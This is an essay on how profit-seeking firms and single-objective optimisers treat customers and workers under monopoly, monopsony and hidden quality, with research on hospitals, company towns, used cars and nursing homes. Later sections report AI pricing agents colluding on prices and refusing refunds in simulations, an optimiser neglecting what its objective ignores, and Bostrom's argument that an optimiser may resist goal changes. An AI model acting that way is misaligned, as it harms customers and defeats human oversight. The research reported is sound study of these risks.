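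The reform covered all of England at once, so there was no unaffected region to use as a comparison. But the right to choose makes little difference to patients with only one hospital within reach, so researchers compared how results changed after 2006 in places with many hospitals and in places with few.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) uses heart attack deaths to test whether competition improves hospitals. Hospitals don't compete for heart attack patients, because these patients rarely choose where they go. This makes the comparison fairer, since a hospital's death rate can't fall merely because healthier people have started choosing it. The approach assumes that competing for planned patients leads managers to improve the whole hospital. Between 2002 and 2008, about 14 per cent of heart attack patients died within 30 days. After the reform,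 the death rate fell faster where there was more competition, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation increase in competition.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, used a similar design and reached a similar result. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) gives their main figures. Heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The gap was similar for deaths from all causes, and the hospitals facing more competition did not spend detectably more. Valuing each year of life at $100,000, the researchers estimated the benefit at about $479 million a year.

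The NHS hospitals in these studies were not single-objective optimisers. They are public bodies whose staff mostly want their patients to get better, and employees interviewed during the reforms were keen for their hospital to be known as the best place for a particular operation. Still, the hospitals had to cover their costs and could keep any surplus, and the government sometimes removed the managers of those that did badly. The results show that financial pressure from patients' choices can improve care, but not how much care would have improved if the hospitals had cared only about money.

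The main contrary evidence comes from the planned operations for which the hospitals were actually competing. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, measured emergency readmissions within 28 days of discharge. The reform raised the rate after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none, against a pre-reform rate of 5.72 per cent. For knee replacements the difference was 0.30 points, against 1.9 per cent. For both operations, hospitals with more rivals also had longer waiting times and discharged patients sooner. The researchers found no effect on the quality of heart bypass surgery.

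Moscelli and colleagues confirmed that deaths among heart attack patients fell, as did deaths among emergency patients with broken hips, so the two sets of findings can both be right. Hospitals may have moved effort from planned operations to emergencies. Moscelli and colleagues favour a financial explanation. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass. When patients can choose, better quality attracts more of them, so a hospital that loses money on every extra patient has a reason to be less attractive.

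American studies found similar results. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, was associated with more deaths in California, and suggested that Medicare was paying hospitals too little for heart attack care. According to *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, the same study found that competition for patients in private health plans reduced deaths. These results suggest that hospitals compete for the patients who are profitable to treat.

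Fixing the price matters too. In the 1990s NHS hospitals could compete on price as well as quality, and Cooper and colleagues cite two studies from that period in which more competition was associated with more heart attack deaths. One possible reason is that hospitals put their resources into waiting times and other things purchasers could easily see. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 more recent studies. Competition was associated with better care in eight and worse care in one, while two had mixed results and three found no clear link. This is reasonable evidence that competition usually helps when prices are fixed, though counting studies this way ignores differences in their quality.

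Moscelli and colleagues also modelled a hospital that cared only about profit and had a waiting list. It would treat patients up to the point where one more cost as much as the fixed price, and enough patients would be waiting to reach that number whatever the quality of care. Spending on quality would bring in no extra revenue, so the hospital would keep quality at the minimum. If a rival opened nearby and some patients left, the queue would get shorter, but the hospital would treat as many people as before and quality would stay at the minimum. The hospital would have a reason to improve only if the price were high enough to clear the queue.

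## What changes when people have nowhere else to go

Suppose a quarry is the only employer in a remote valley, and its owner cares only about profit. Each worker adds 40 a day to the quarry's income after every cost except wages. People in the valley differ in how else they could spend the day, so the quarry has to pay more to attract more of them. To fill *L* jobs, it must offer everyone a wage of

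10 + *L*

The first worker would come for 11 a day and the thirtieth for 40. If many quarries competed for these people, they would bid the wage up to 40, as the two bakeries did for their assistant, and 30 people would work.

The sole quarry stops at 15 workers and pays them 25 a day each. To hire a sixteenth, it would have to pay her 26 and raise the other 15 workers' pay by 1 each, which would add 41 to its costs and only 40 to its revenue. With 15 workers, it makes a profit of 225 a day. Economists call a market with one buyer a *monopsony*.

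Under competition, the workers would have been 450 a day better off in total than with their outside options. At the sole quarry they are 112.5 better off. The quarry gains 225, and the other 112.5 is lost because 15 people who would have worked for 40 or less stay at home. Yet the quarry has met everyone's participation constraint, since the fifteenth worker gets exactly her outside option and the others get more.

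The others get more only because the quarry pays everyone the same. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey of research on employers' power, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) suggest that workers' sense of fairness may be one reason firms don't tailor pay to each person's alternatives. If the quarry knew every worker's outside option and could set each wage separately, it would hire all 30, pay each the least she would accept and keep the whole 450. Closer attention to what individual workers want would leave them with nothing beyond their outside options.

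A legal minimum wage can raise both pay and employment here. If the law set a floor of 30, twenty people would want to work, and the quarry would hire them all because it could no longer hold wages down by hiring fewer. If the floor were above 40, it would hire nobody.

The general rule depends on the *elasticity of labour supply*, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1 per cent. One more worker costs the firm her own wage plus the raise that everyone else gets, and that raise comes to the wage divided by the elasticity. The firm stops hiring when the total equals what she adds, which means that

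*(what one more worker adds − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ elasticity of labour supply*

This gap is the markdown. At the quarry it is 15, or 60 per cent of the wage, and the elasticity is 1.67. In *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, Boal and Ransom give the example of a firm that would lose 5 per cent of its workers if it cut wages by 1 per cent, and so would choose a markdown of 20 per cent. Under perfect competition, a firm that cut its wage would lose all its workers, so the elasticity is infinite and the markdown is zero.

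### Three owners of the same monopoly

A seller without rivals follows a matching rule:

*(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand*

In the paperclip market, where a box costs 40 to make and the price is 100 minus the number sold, competing firms sell 60 boxes at 40. A sole seller maximising profit sells 30 boxes at 70 and makes a profit of 900. At that price, a 1 per cent increase would reduce its sales by 2.33 per cent, so the rule gives a markup of 43 per cent of the price, or 30 out of 70.

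When he is the only seller, the owner who wanted to support a donkey sanctuary also charges 70 and gives the 900 profit to the sanctuary, so his customers would notice no difference between him and the profit-seeker.

They would notice a difference if the owner wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist. This owner spends all the firm's revenue on making boxes of paperclips, which cost 40 each to make, so more revenue means more boxes. Revenue is highest when the firm sells 50 boxes at 50 each, which brings in 2,500 and pays for 62.5 boxes. The firm sells 50 and keeps 12.5. An owner who wanted as many boxes as possible to be *sold* would cut the price to 40 and sell 60.

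| What the sole seller wants | Price | Boxes sold | Boxes kept | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 70 | 30 | 0 | 450 |
| Paperclips made | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| Paperclips sold | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1,800 |

None of these owners gives buyers' preferences any weight. Buyers do better under the two paperclip enthusiasts because those owners' goals happen to require more sales. Another goal could be worse for buyers than profit. An owner who disliked seeing paperclips in use could charge 90 and still cover the firm's costs, whereas under competition that owner would have lost every customer.

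Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, derive a general formula of this kind for a firm with sole control of an AI that can do certain people's jobs. They multiply the right-hand side of the markup rule by a number, *M*, that reflects the firm's motives. *M* is 1 if the firm wants only profit. Concern for everybody's welfare lowers *M* towards 0, at which price equals cost. Concern about disrupting workers' lives can raise it above 1, because a more expensive AI displaces fewer people. The three paperclip sellers have *M* values of 1, 0.2 and 0.

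Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work of each at half the cost. A firm that valued welfare as well as profit would charge less than one that sought only profit, while a firm that valued stable jobs as well as profit would at first charge more. They conclude that a powerful AI company usually does the most social good by not exploiting its market power. This conclusion does not account for risks to human survival, which are outside the model. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of Anthropic, one of the companies whose stated social aims prompted the question.

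### Which customers a monopolist listens to

A sole seller still has a reason to offer quality, as the bakery did when it spent 4 on better ingredients. That example considered only one customer. When there are several, the seller's reason to offer quality depends on which of them would leave.

Suppose a village's only bakery sells one kind of loaf at one price to ten customers. Six would pay up to 10 for a loaf, whatever the flour. The other four would pay up to 12 for an ordinary loaf or 15 for one made with better flour. An ordinary loaf costs 6 to make and a better one costs 7. The bakery earns most by selling ordinary loaves to everyone at 10, for a profit of 40. If it used better flour, it would still have to charge 10 to keep the six, and its profit would fall to 30. Selling better loaves at 15 to only the other four would earn it 32.

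So the bakery uses ordinary flour, even though better flour would cost only 10 and be worth 12 in total, 3 to each of the four bread lovers. The bakery ignores this because the four buy its bread anyway. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the limited information in prices. A seller can learn from them how much quality is worth to customers who are close to leaving, but not how much it is worth to those who would stay regardless. A regulator trying to correct this would need to know the average value across all customers, which prices don't reveal either.

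The mistake can also go the other way. If the fussy customers were the ones about to leave, the bakery might put expensive flour in everyone's bread, although most customers would rather have a cheaper loaf. If the four became willing to pay 18 for a better loaf, the bakery could make 44 by serving only them, and it would drop the other six.

Selling two kinds of loaf would solve the flour problem without helping the bread lovers. The bakery could charge 10 for the ordinary loaf and 13 for the better one, which would raise its profit to 48 and leave the four as well off as before. Free entry would help them, because competition from rivals would bring the price of the better loaf down to its cost of 7, leaving each of them 8 better off than with no bread.

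The same problem affects working conditions. Caldwell and colleagues cite Sharma (2023), who studied Brazilian textile firms after a change in trade rules. Women were less likely than men to leave for better pay elsewhere (an elasticity of about 1.2, against 2.7 for men), and the firms provided too few of the conditions women valued. Those conditions accounted for the entire gap in total compensation between men and women that the firms' power over workers had created.

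### How much power employers have

Few workers face a single employer, so economists measure an employer's power by how many workers it would lose if it alone cut its wages. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of this elasticity. The median estimate was 1.9, and half the estimates lay between 1.2 and 3.7. By the markdown rule, an employer facing an elasticity of 1.9 would pay about two-thirds of what its last worker adds.

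Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) reached a similar figure with a different method in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*. They used American manufacturing plants' records of inputs and output to estimate how much one more worker would add to revenue, and compared that with the wage. The average worker was paid 65 cents for each dollar that one more worker would add. The gap between pay and what workers add narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s, then widened sharply.

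The two figures agree, but both are uncertain. Caldwell and colleagues warn that estimates like Yeh's depend heavily on assumptions about how plants turn labour and materials into goods. The studies of elasticity also disagree with one another. Those that use a change in wages find an average of about 1.4, while those that follow firms after a jump in demand for their products find more than 4, perhaps because growing firms also recruit harder or improve conditions. A low elasticity also doesn't prove that a firm pays badly, since the firm may need to pay more to get careful work or may face a legal minimum wage. Still, nearly all the elasticity estimates are far too low to be consistent with perfect competition.

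Employers can have this kind of power even when there are many of them. Dube and colleagues (2020) offered randomly chosen rates of pay for labelling pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where many employers post small online jobs. The elasticity was only about 0.1. In experiments with Uber drivers, those who could also drive for its rival Lyft were significantly more responsive to pay. Caldwell and colleagues think employers' power probably comes mainly from workers caring about the particular features of jobs. The bakery assistant, for example, prefers hours that fit around her child's school day, which makes her less likely to leave and lets the bakery pay her less.

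The period over which a firm counts its profit matters too. Bassier and Manning (2025), also cited by Caldwell and colleagues, found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, because people take time to change jobs. An employer that considered only the short run might pay 60 per cent of what a worker adds, while one that looked further ahead might pay over 80 per cent. Boal and Ransom describe an older study of American hospitals, in which a hospital that cut wages by 1 per cent would lose 1.3 per cent of its nurses immediately and 4 per cent within three years.

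Employers can also remove their workers' alternatives on purpose. Until 1976, a "reserve clause" in American baseball contracts tied each player to one team. Boal and Ransom report estimates that players under the clause were paid less than half of what they contributed, possibly as little as a seventh. Rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and salaries rose quickly each time. When the established league bought out or absorbed a rival, salaries usually fell by about half. After 1976, players with six years' experience could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the gap between their pay and their contribution had almost disappeared. Teams needed skilled players throughout, but pay rose when players could take their skill elsewhere.

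Similar restrictions survive in ordinary jobs. Some American franchise chains have barred their branches from hiring one another's workers. Employers also use non-compete agreements to stop people from leaving for a rival, even in fast food, where workers have no plausible trade secrets to take. A profit-maximising firm would adopt such terms whenever they saved more in wages than they cost in recruitment. Workers who see the clause beforehand may demand extra pay for accepting it, but only if they have a better offer at that point.

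### Company towns

Coal towns are the usual example of a workforce with nowhere else to go. Boyd's *The Company Town* describes towns where one firm owned the houses, hired the police and ran the store. In the early 1920s, between 65 and 80 per cent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns. Leases usually let the company end a tenancy with about five days' notice, and companies commonly evicted strikers. In the familiar account, given in West Virginia University's *Economic Control*, miners spent their wages in advance using scrip, the company's own form of credit, at company stores that often inflated their prices. Many had nothing left on payday and fell further into debt.

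The economic historian Price Fishback disputed much of this in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (1986). He found that prices at company stores were generally close to those at nearby independent stores, and that miners were generally not in debt to the store. Mines competed for workers, so a company that overcharged at its store would have had to pay higher wages. One West Virginia operator attracted workers during a boom by cutting store prices "to the bone". Between 16 and 37 per cent of the recruits brought to the Stonega company's mines on arranged transport left without doing any work, often for other mines.

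In a 1922 government survey, food cost 4.2 per cent more at company stores than at independent ones in southern West Virginia, and 7 per cent more in Alabama, which gives an idea of how much company stores could overcharge. Boyd also reports Fishback's finding that companies offering exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid wages about 3.4 per cent lower, as we would expect from the bakery example.

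*Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (Boal, 1995) examines wages using records from non-union mines in West Virginia between 1897 and 1932. A mine that cut pay by 1 per cent would have lost at least 2 per cent of its workforce the same year, and eventually most of its workforce. According to Boal and Ransom, this implies that mine owners who thought about the future would have pushed wages only about 5 per cent below the value miners added.

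But miners who could easily move to the next mine may have been unable to reach a better coalfield. Boyd compared food prices across mining districts and found them up to 15 per cent lower where few miners lived in company towns. Incomes adjusted for those prices were about 70 per cent higher in a district like Illinois than in districts where company towns were common. Boyd concluded that miners moved within districts but not between them. Illinois miners also had a strong union, so company towns may not explain the whole difference. Overall, the evidence suggests that rival mines prevented the worst abuses in most towns but did not make miners in those districts well off. We can infer little from it about what a company could do during a strike, when its workers risked losing their homes.

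The United Fruit Company, a banana producer, held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, compared places on either side of the concession's boundary and found that living standards were higher on the company's side and stayed higher long after it left. According to company documents, it invested in schools and health care because it was struggling to attract and keep enough workers. It invested more where workers could move more easily. In a research brief of the same title, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten add that when workers can't easily move, a company like this can leave both the area and the country worse off. The company's need for labour was therefore not enough to make local people better off unless workers could also leave.

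### When slack helps workers

Weak competition can help workers, because it gives managers room to be generous. In the 1980s, American companies faced the threat of hostile takeover, in which an outside investor buys a company against its managers' wishes and may replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws making such takeovers much harder. *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, an early study of these laws by Bertrand and Mullainathan, found that annual wages at the protected firms rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500.

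Bertrand and Mullainathan then looked at individual factories in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Each law covered firms legally registered in the state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare factories in the same place before and after a law passed. For example, they could compare two New York factories, one owned by a Delaware-registered company and the other by a California-registered one, before and after Delaware passed its law. At protected firms, production workers' pay rose by about 1 per cent and white-collar pay by about 4 per cent. The firms closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell.

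*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that wages and other costs rose after the laws only in industries where competition was weak. In the least competitive fifth of industries, annual profit as a share of firms' assets fell by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. Other changes may explain part of these effects, since firms had other defences against takeover and courts were changing the rules at the same time. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the paperclip market.

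The workers gained because their managers wanted something besides profit. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that managers may have raised pay to avoid conflict with unions or to get on better with staff. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A single-objective optimiser has no second goal of this kind. If it pursued profit, freedom from takeover would give it no reason to raise pay, and if it pursued paperclips, it would use any spare resources to make more of them.

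Caldwell and colleagues cite a study by Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) of companies that brought in managers with business degrees, who focused more on profit. Wages fell, especially for blue-collar workers, and more people quit. Profits rose, but productivity did not change. Caldwell and colleagues infer that these companies could have paid less all along, but that workplace norms had stopped their previous managers from doing so. A company can therefore treat its workers better than it needs to for years, then stop soon after a manager with a narrower aim takes charge.

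### Owners who are also customers

A monopolist's owners may also buy what it sells. If every buyer of paperclips owned a share of the firm in proportion to their purchases, they would gain nothing by overcharging themselves. They would want the price set at 40, where the firm makes no profit but they gain 1,800 as buyers.

Suppose instead that the owners make half of all purchases and are otherwise typical customers. At the profit-maximising price of 70, they get 900 in profit and half of the buyers' gain of 450, for a total of 1,125. At 60, the firm sells 40 boxes, its profit falls to 800 and the buyers' gain rises to 800. The owners now get 1,200, the most they can get at any price. Buyers who own no shares also benefit, although no owner is trying to help them.

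José Azar and Xavier Vives extended this idea to a whole economy in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (2021). In their model, each firm serves its shareholders' overall welfare, including both the profits they receive and the prices they pay for goods. When the same investors own several firms in one industry, those firms compete less with one another, and employment and real wages fall. But employment can rise under some conditions if their holdings span several industries, because one industry's expansion benefits the others they own.

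This gives customers some protection even without competition, but only if the firm's goal includes what its owners want as buyers. A firm told to maximise profit would charge 70 even if its owners would prefer 60. In practice, the people who own most of the shares are much richer than the typical customer, so they have far more to gain from a high profit than from cheaper paperclips.

### Several sellers and no competition

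Customers may also find that every shop charges the same high price. Suppose two firms sell paperclips and both charge 70. They share the 30 sales and make 450 each. If one cuts its price to 69, it takes the whole market, sells 31 boxes and makes 899. But if the other responds by selling at 40 for one round, the firm that undercut it loses the 450 it would have made, which cancels its gain of 449. Firms that expect such a response, and care enough about later rounds, have a reason to leave the price at 70. Keeping the price high is harder with ten firms, because each makes only 90 at that price and it would take about nine rounds of price war to cancel what an undercutter gains.

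Human managers often reach such an arrangement by talking to one another, which competition law generally forbids. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe research showing that pricing algorithms can reach it without any agreement. In the best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each began with no knowledge of the market, tried different prices and increasingly chose those that had earned it the most profit. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher one.

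Hadfield and Koh report other possible explanations for the high prices. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that pricing programs may settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too early, and found that forcing them to try more alternatives brought prices closer to the competitive level. If so, the programs are poor optimisers, and better ones might compete harder. Which explanation is right matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, but customers pay too much either way.

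Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues (2024) studied after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted the software increased their margins if they had competitors nearby, but not if they were local monopolies. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose only when both had adopted it. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, the monopolies' margins should have risen too.

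Language models can behave in the same way. Fish and colleagues (2024) had models set prices in a simulated market, and the prices settled above the competitive level without the models being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Today's models can plan much further ahead, so they should more easily identify the benefit of keeping prices high. AI agents running simulated vending machines have even agreed on prices openly.

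AI could also strengthen competition. Hadfield and Koh note that software agents shopping for people may be better informed than people are and able to compare sellers more easily. A firm that cut its price would then win customers faster. But its rivals could also see the cut and match it sooner, which would reduce what the firm gains by cutting first.

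## When workers and buyers cannot see or punish bad treatment

Customers who are free to leave a shop still need to know of a reason to leave. The competing bakeries spent 4 a loaf on better ingredients because buyers valued them and would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Suppose instead that the better flour's only benefit is that it contains less of a tasteless substance that harms people slowly. A baker who switches to cheaper flour then saves 4 a loaf and loses no customers.

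Competition now forces the honest baker to switch to cheap flour too or close, because his loaf costs 10 to make and his rivals can sell one that looks the same for 6. Buyers who work out what has happened will expect cheap flour everywhere, and going to another shop won't help them. They pay 6 for bread worth 10 to them, so they are 4 better off than with no bread, down from 8 when they could judge the flour.

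Workers can lose out in the same way. In Rosen's example, a firm fits a dust filter only to avoid paying a higher wage. If workers can't tell whether the filter works, the firm must pay the same wage with or without it, so it gains nothing by buying the filter.

### The market for used cars

Hidden quality can also stop people from trading at all, as Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car). In a version of his example, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value in that range equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

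At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

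Trade fails because owners know more about their cars than buyers do and can't prove what they know. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit both.

Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of people who are cheated and the loss of the honest business it drives out. He mentioned Indian housewives who had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar. Somebody had deliberately added stones that matched the rice in colour and shape.

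An indifferent seller with a good car also loses from this, so it has a reason to convince buyers that the car is good. It can offer a guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. It can also sell under a brand name, which Akerlof said gives customers a means of retaliation, because they can stop buying anything with that name. He thought this explained why chain restaurants in the United States so often stood beside highways between cities, where a driver may never pass the same restaurant again but will pass others in the chain.

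### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing business is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers value only wealth, not honesty itself. They also assumed the most severe punishment possible, in which a firm that cheats one customer is found out by all the others at once and never trusted again.

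Even so, they found that a firm charging the perfectly competitive price would always cheat, because that price only covers its costs and leaves it no future profit to lose. Honesty is more profitable only when the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the future profit it puts at risk, so buyers may have to pay more than cost to get what they were promised.

How much more depends on how long cheating takes to be discovered. Suppose the honest baker's sales would stay steady indefinitely, the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, and all his customers would leave for good once they learned about the cheap flour. If they would find out after a year, a profit of 0.20 a loaf is enough to keep him honest, so good bread can sell for 10.20. If they would find out only after ten years, he needs a profit of about 2.52 a loaf. If it would take more than about 14 years, he needs over 4, and buyers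 would be better off buying the cheap loaf at 6 and accepting the harm. Reputation therefore gives little protection against damage that takes decades to appear.

A profit like this would normally attract new bakeries that cut the price, but here buyers would take a lower price as a sign of cheap flour. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. On this view, an advertisement can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the firm has something to lose.

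The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a customer who normally brings a shop a profit of 0.50 a week asks for a refund that would cost it 3. If the shop has 52 weeks left to trade, her custom is worth 26. Refusing saves 3 but loses money on average if the chance of driving her away is above 3 ÷ 26, or about 11.5 per cent. If the shop has four weeks left, her custom is worth only 2, so refusing is more profitable even if she is certain to leave.

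These figures do not discount later profit. Discounting would make refusal slightly more attractive. An optimiser that counted profit only over the next four weeks would also refuse, even if the shop were going to stay open for years. AI agents running simulated businesses have actually refused refunds.

Other customers can change the result if they hear about the refusal. If ten regular customers would all leave together, a refusal with four weeks to go puts 20 at risk instead of 2, and is a mistake if the chance of losing them is above 15 per cent. A village's only shop can refuse more safely, because its angry customers still need groceries.

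When sales depend on trust, a known closing date removes a firm's reason to be honest in any period. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat however much people pay. Buyers who expect this will pay only for what they can check. The firm then has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm can stay honest if nobody knows exactly when it will stop trading.

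### What happens to whatever nobody counts

Customers can usually see part of what they are buying. They know the price of a loaf and whether it is fresh, but may know nothing about the flour. Since they reward only what they can see, a seller has a reason to move money and effort away from the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had gone further in 1989, giving geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's rating.

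Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer can do best by offering no bonus. Suppose a builder is content to work 30 hours a week for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides the time. The homeowner can tell whether he finishes on schedule but not how careful he is. If she pays only the flat fee, he will agree to spend 20 hours on careful work and 10 on keeping to the schedule. If she adds even a small bonus for finishing early, every hour of care costs him part of the bonus, so he spends all his time on speed. If a house built without care is worthless to her, she does better paying only the flat fee.

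The result assumes that the builder finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. If that is only roughly true, a weak bonus may do more good than harm. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second.

The flat fee works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, and to follow the homeowner's wishes when he loses nothing by doing so. A single-objective optimiser would have no spare hours for her, because it would use them all to pursue its own objective.

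People who design AI systems face a similar difficulty to people who write contracts, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out. Both have to turn what they want into instructions, and they rarely manage to include everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a machine optimises an objective that leaves something out. In their model, people value *L* features of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a gain in one feature requires a loss in another. The machine's objective counts only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*. It therefore solves

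*maximise V(s₁, …, s_J), subject to C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0*

where *s* is the level of each feature, *V* rises with every feature that the machine counts, and *C* is the use of resources beyond what is available, which rises with all of them.

They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature it doesn't count will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature it does count. That would increase its objective, so the machine could not have settled there.

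One of their examples is a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. As it raises them together, the total at first improves, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, so anyone judging the system by its early results would think it a success. But it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

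The harm stops there because nothing in this version can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the harm can grow without limit under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or very bad. This holds, for instance, if each further increase in a feature adds less value relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one feature that the machine ignores must be able to fall far enough.

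### When leaving breaks the theorem

The proof assumes that lowering a feature the objective doesn't count always frees something for the features it does count. This can be false when customers notice the change and leave. The profit-seeking baker's objective doesn't count the quality of the ingredients, but a customer who can judge them will pay 4√*q* more when the baker spends *q* on them. The baker therefore spends 4, as before, because spending less would reduce his profit.

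If she noticed only half the difference, she would pay 2√*q* more and he would spend 1. If she noticed none of it, he would spend nothing, as the theorem implies. An optimiser's spending on a feature can therefore fall gradually as the feature becomes harder to see.

A system can keep treating customers badly even when they notice, as long as they stay. A person may dislike what a social network shows her but keep using it because her friends do. Her attention still earns advertising revenue, so the system has no reason to change.

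Where customers can punish neglect by leaving, a seller has to raise the neglected feature from the lowest possible level to the lowest level they will tolerate. That level depends on the customers' alternatives, and it could still be very low if every seller neglects the same feature.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies that don't depend on anyone leaving. The first is to make the machine keep every feature left out of its objective at its present level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when people care about many things and some of them are unknown. The second is to regularly replace the objective with one that counts whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources it takes. In their model, combining the two eventually leads to the best possible state.

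Regularly replacing the machine's objective works only if the machine lets people do so, changes the world slowly compared with their ability to react, and doesn't needlessly sacrifice features the objective leaves out. If it could make needless sacrifices, the safest choice in the model would be to switch it off immediately. Bostrom argues that an optimiser generally has reason to protect its present goal, which suggests that a capable one might not let people change it.

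### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Customers of American nursing homes can hardly see the quality of care or punish its absence. Many residents are frail or have dementia, and patients tend to choose a home nearby. Government programmes provide about three-quarters of the average home's revenue and pay a fixed amount per day regardless of the quality of care. Earlier studies found that patients respond weakly or not at all to published quality ratings.

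Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. These firms usually buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company must repay, and sell it after three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep a fifth of the profit. The study compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so it concerns the effect of a stronger, shorter-term profit motive rather than the difference between for-profit and charitable ownership.

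The researchers identified 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals and followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who had come for short stays. About one in six of all such patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. After allowing for patients' recorded illnesses and changes in the local market, the death rate in the same homes was 0.3 percentage points higher after purchase than before, a relative increase of about 2 per cent.

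But the homes also began admitting healthier patients, which could have hidden some of the harm. To account for this, the researchers compared each patient's distance to the nearest private-equity home with their distance to the nearest other home. A patient who lived five miles closer to a private-equity home, relative to the alternative, was 2.6 percentage points more likely to go there, while patients' measured health barely varied with this relative distance. By this method, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent. Across all the patients in these homes, that implies about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

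The changes inside the homes fit this result. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient, while the number of registered nurses, whose work is more medical, rose. Deaths rose by a larger proportion among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on assistants to move about and avoid infection. Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* reports that Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, thinks homes have little incentive to provide better care or even keep patients alive, especially when owners focus on short-term results.

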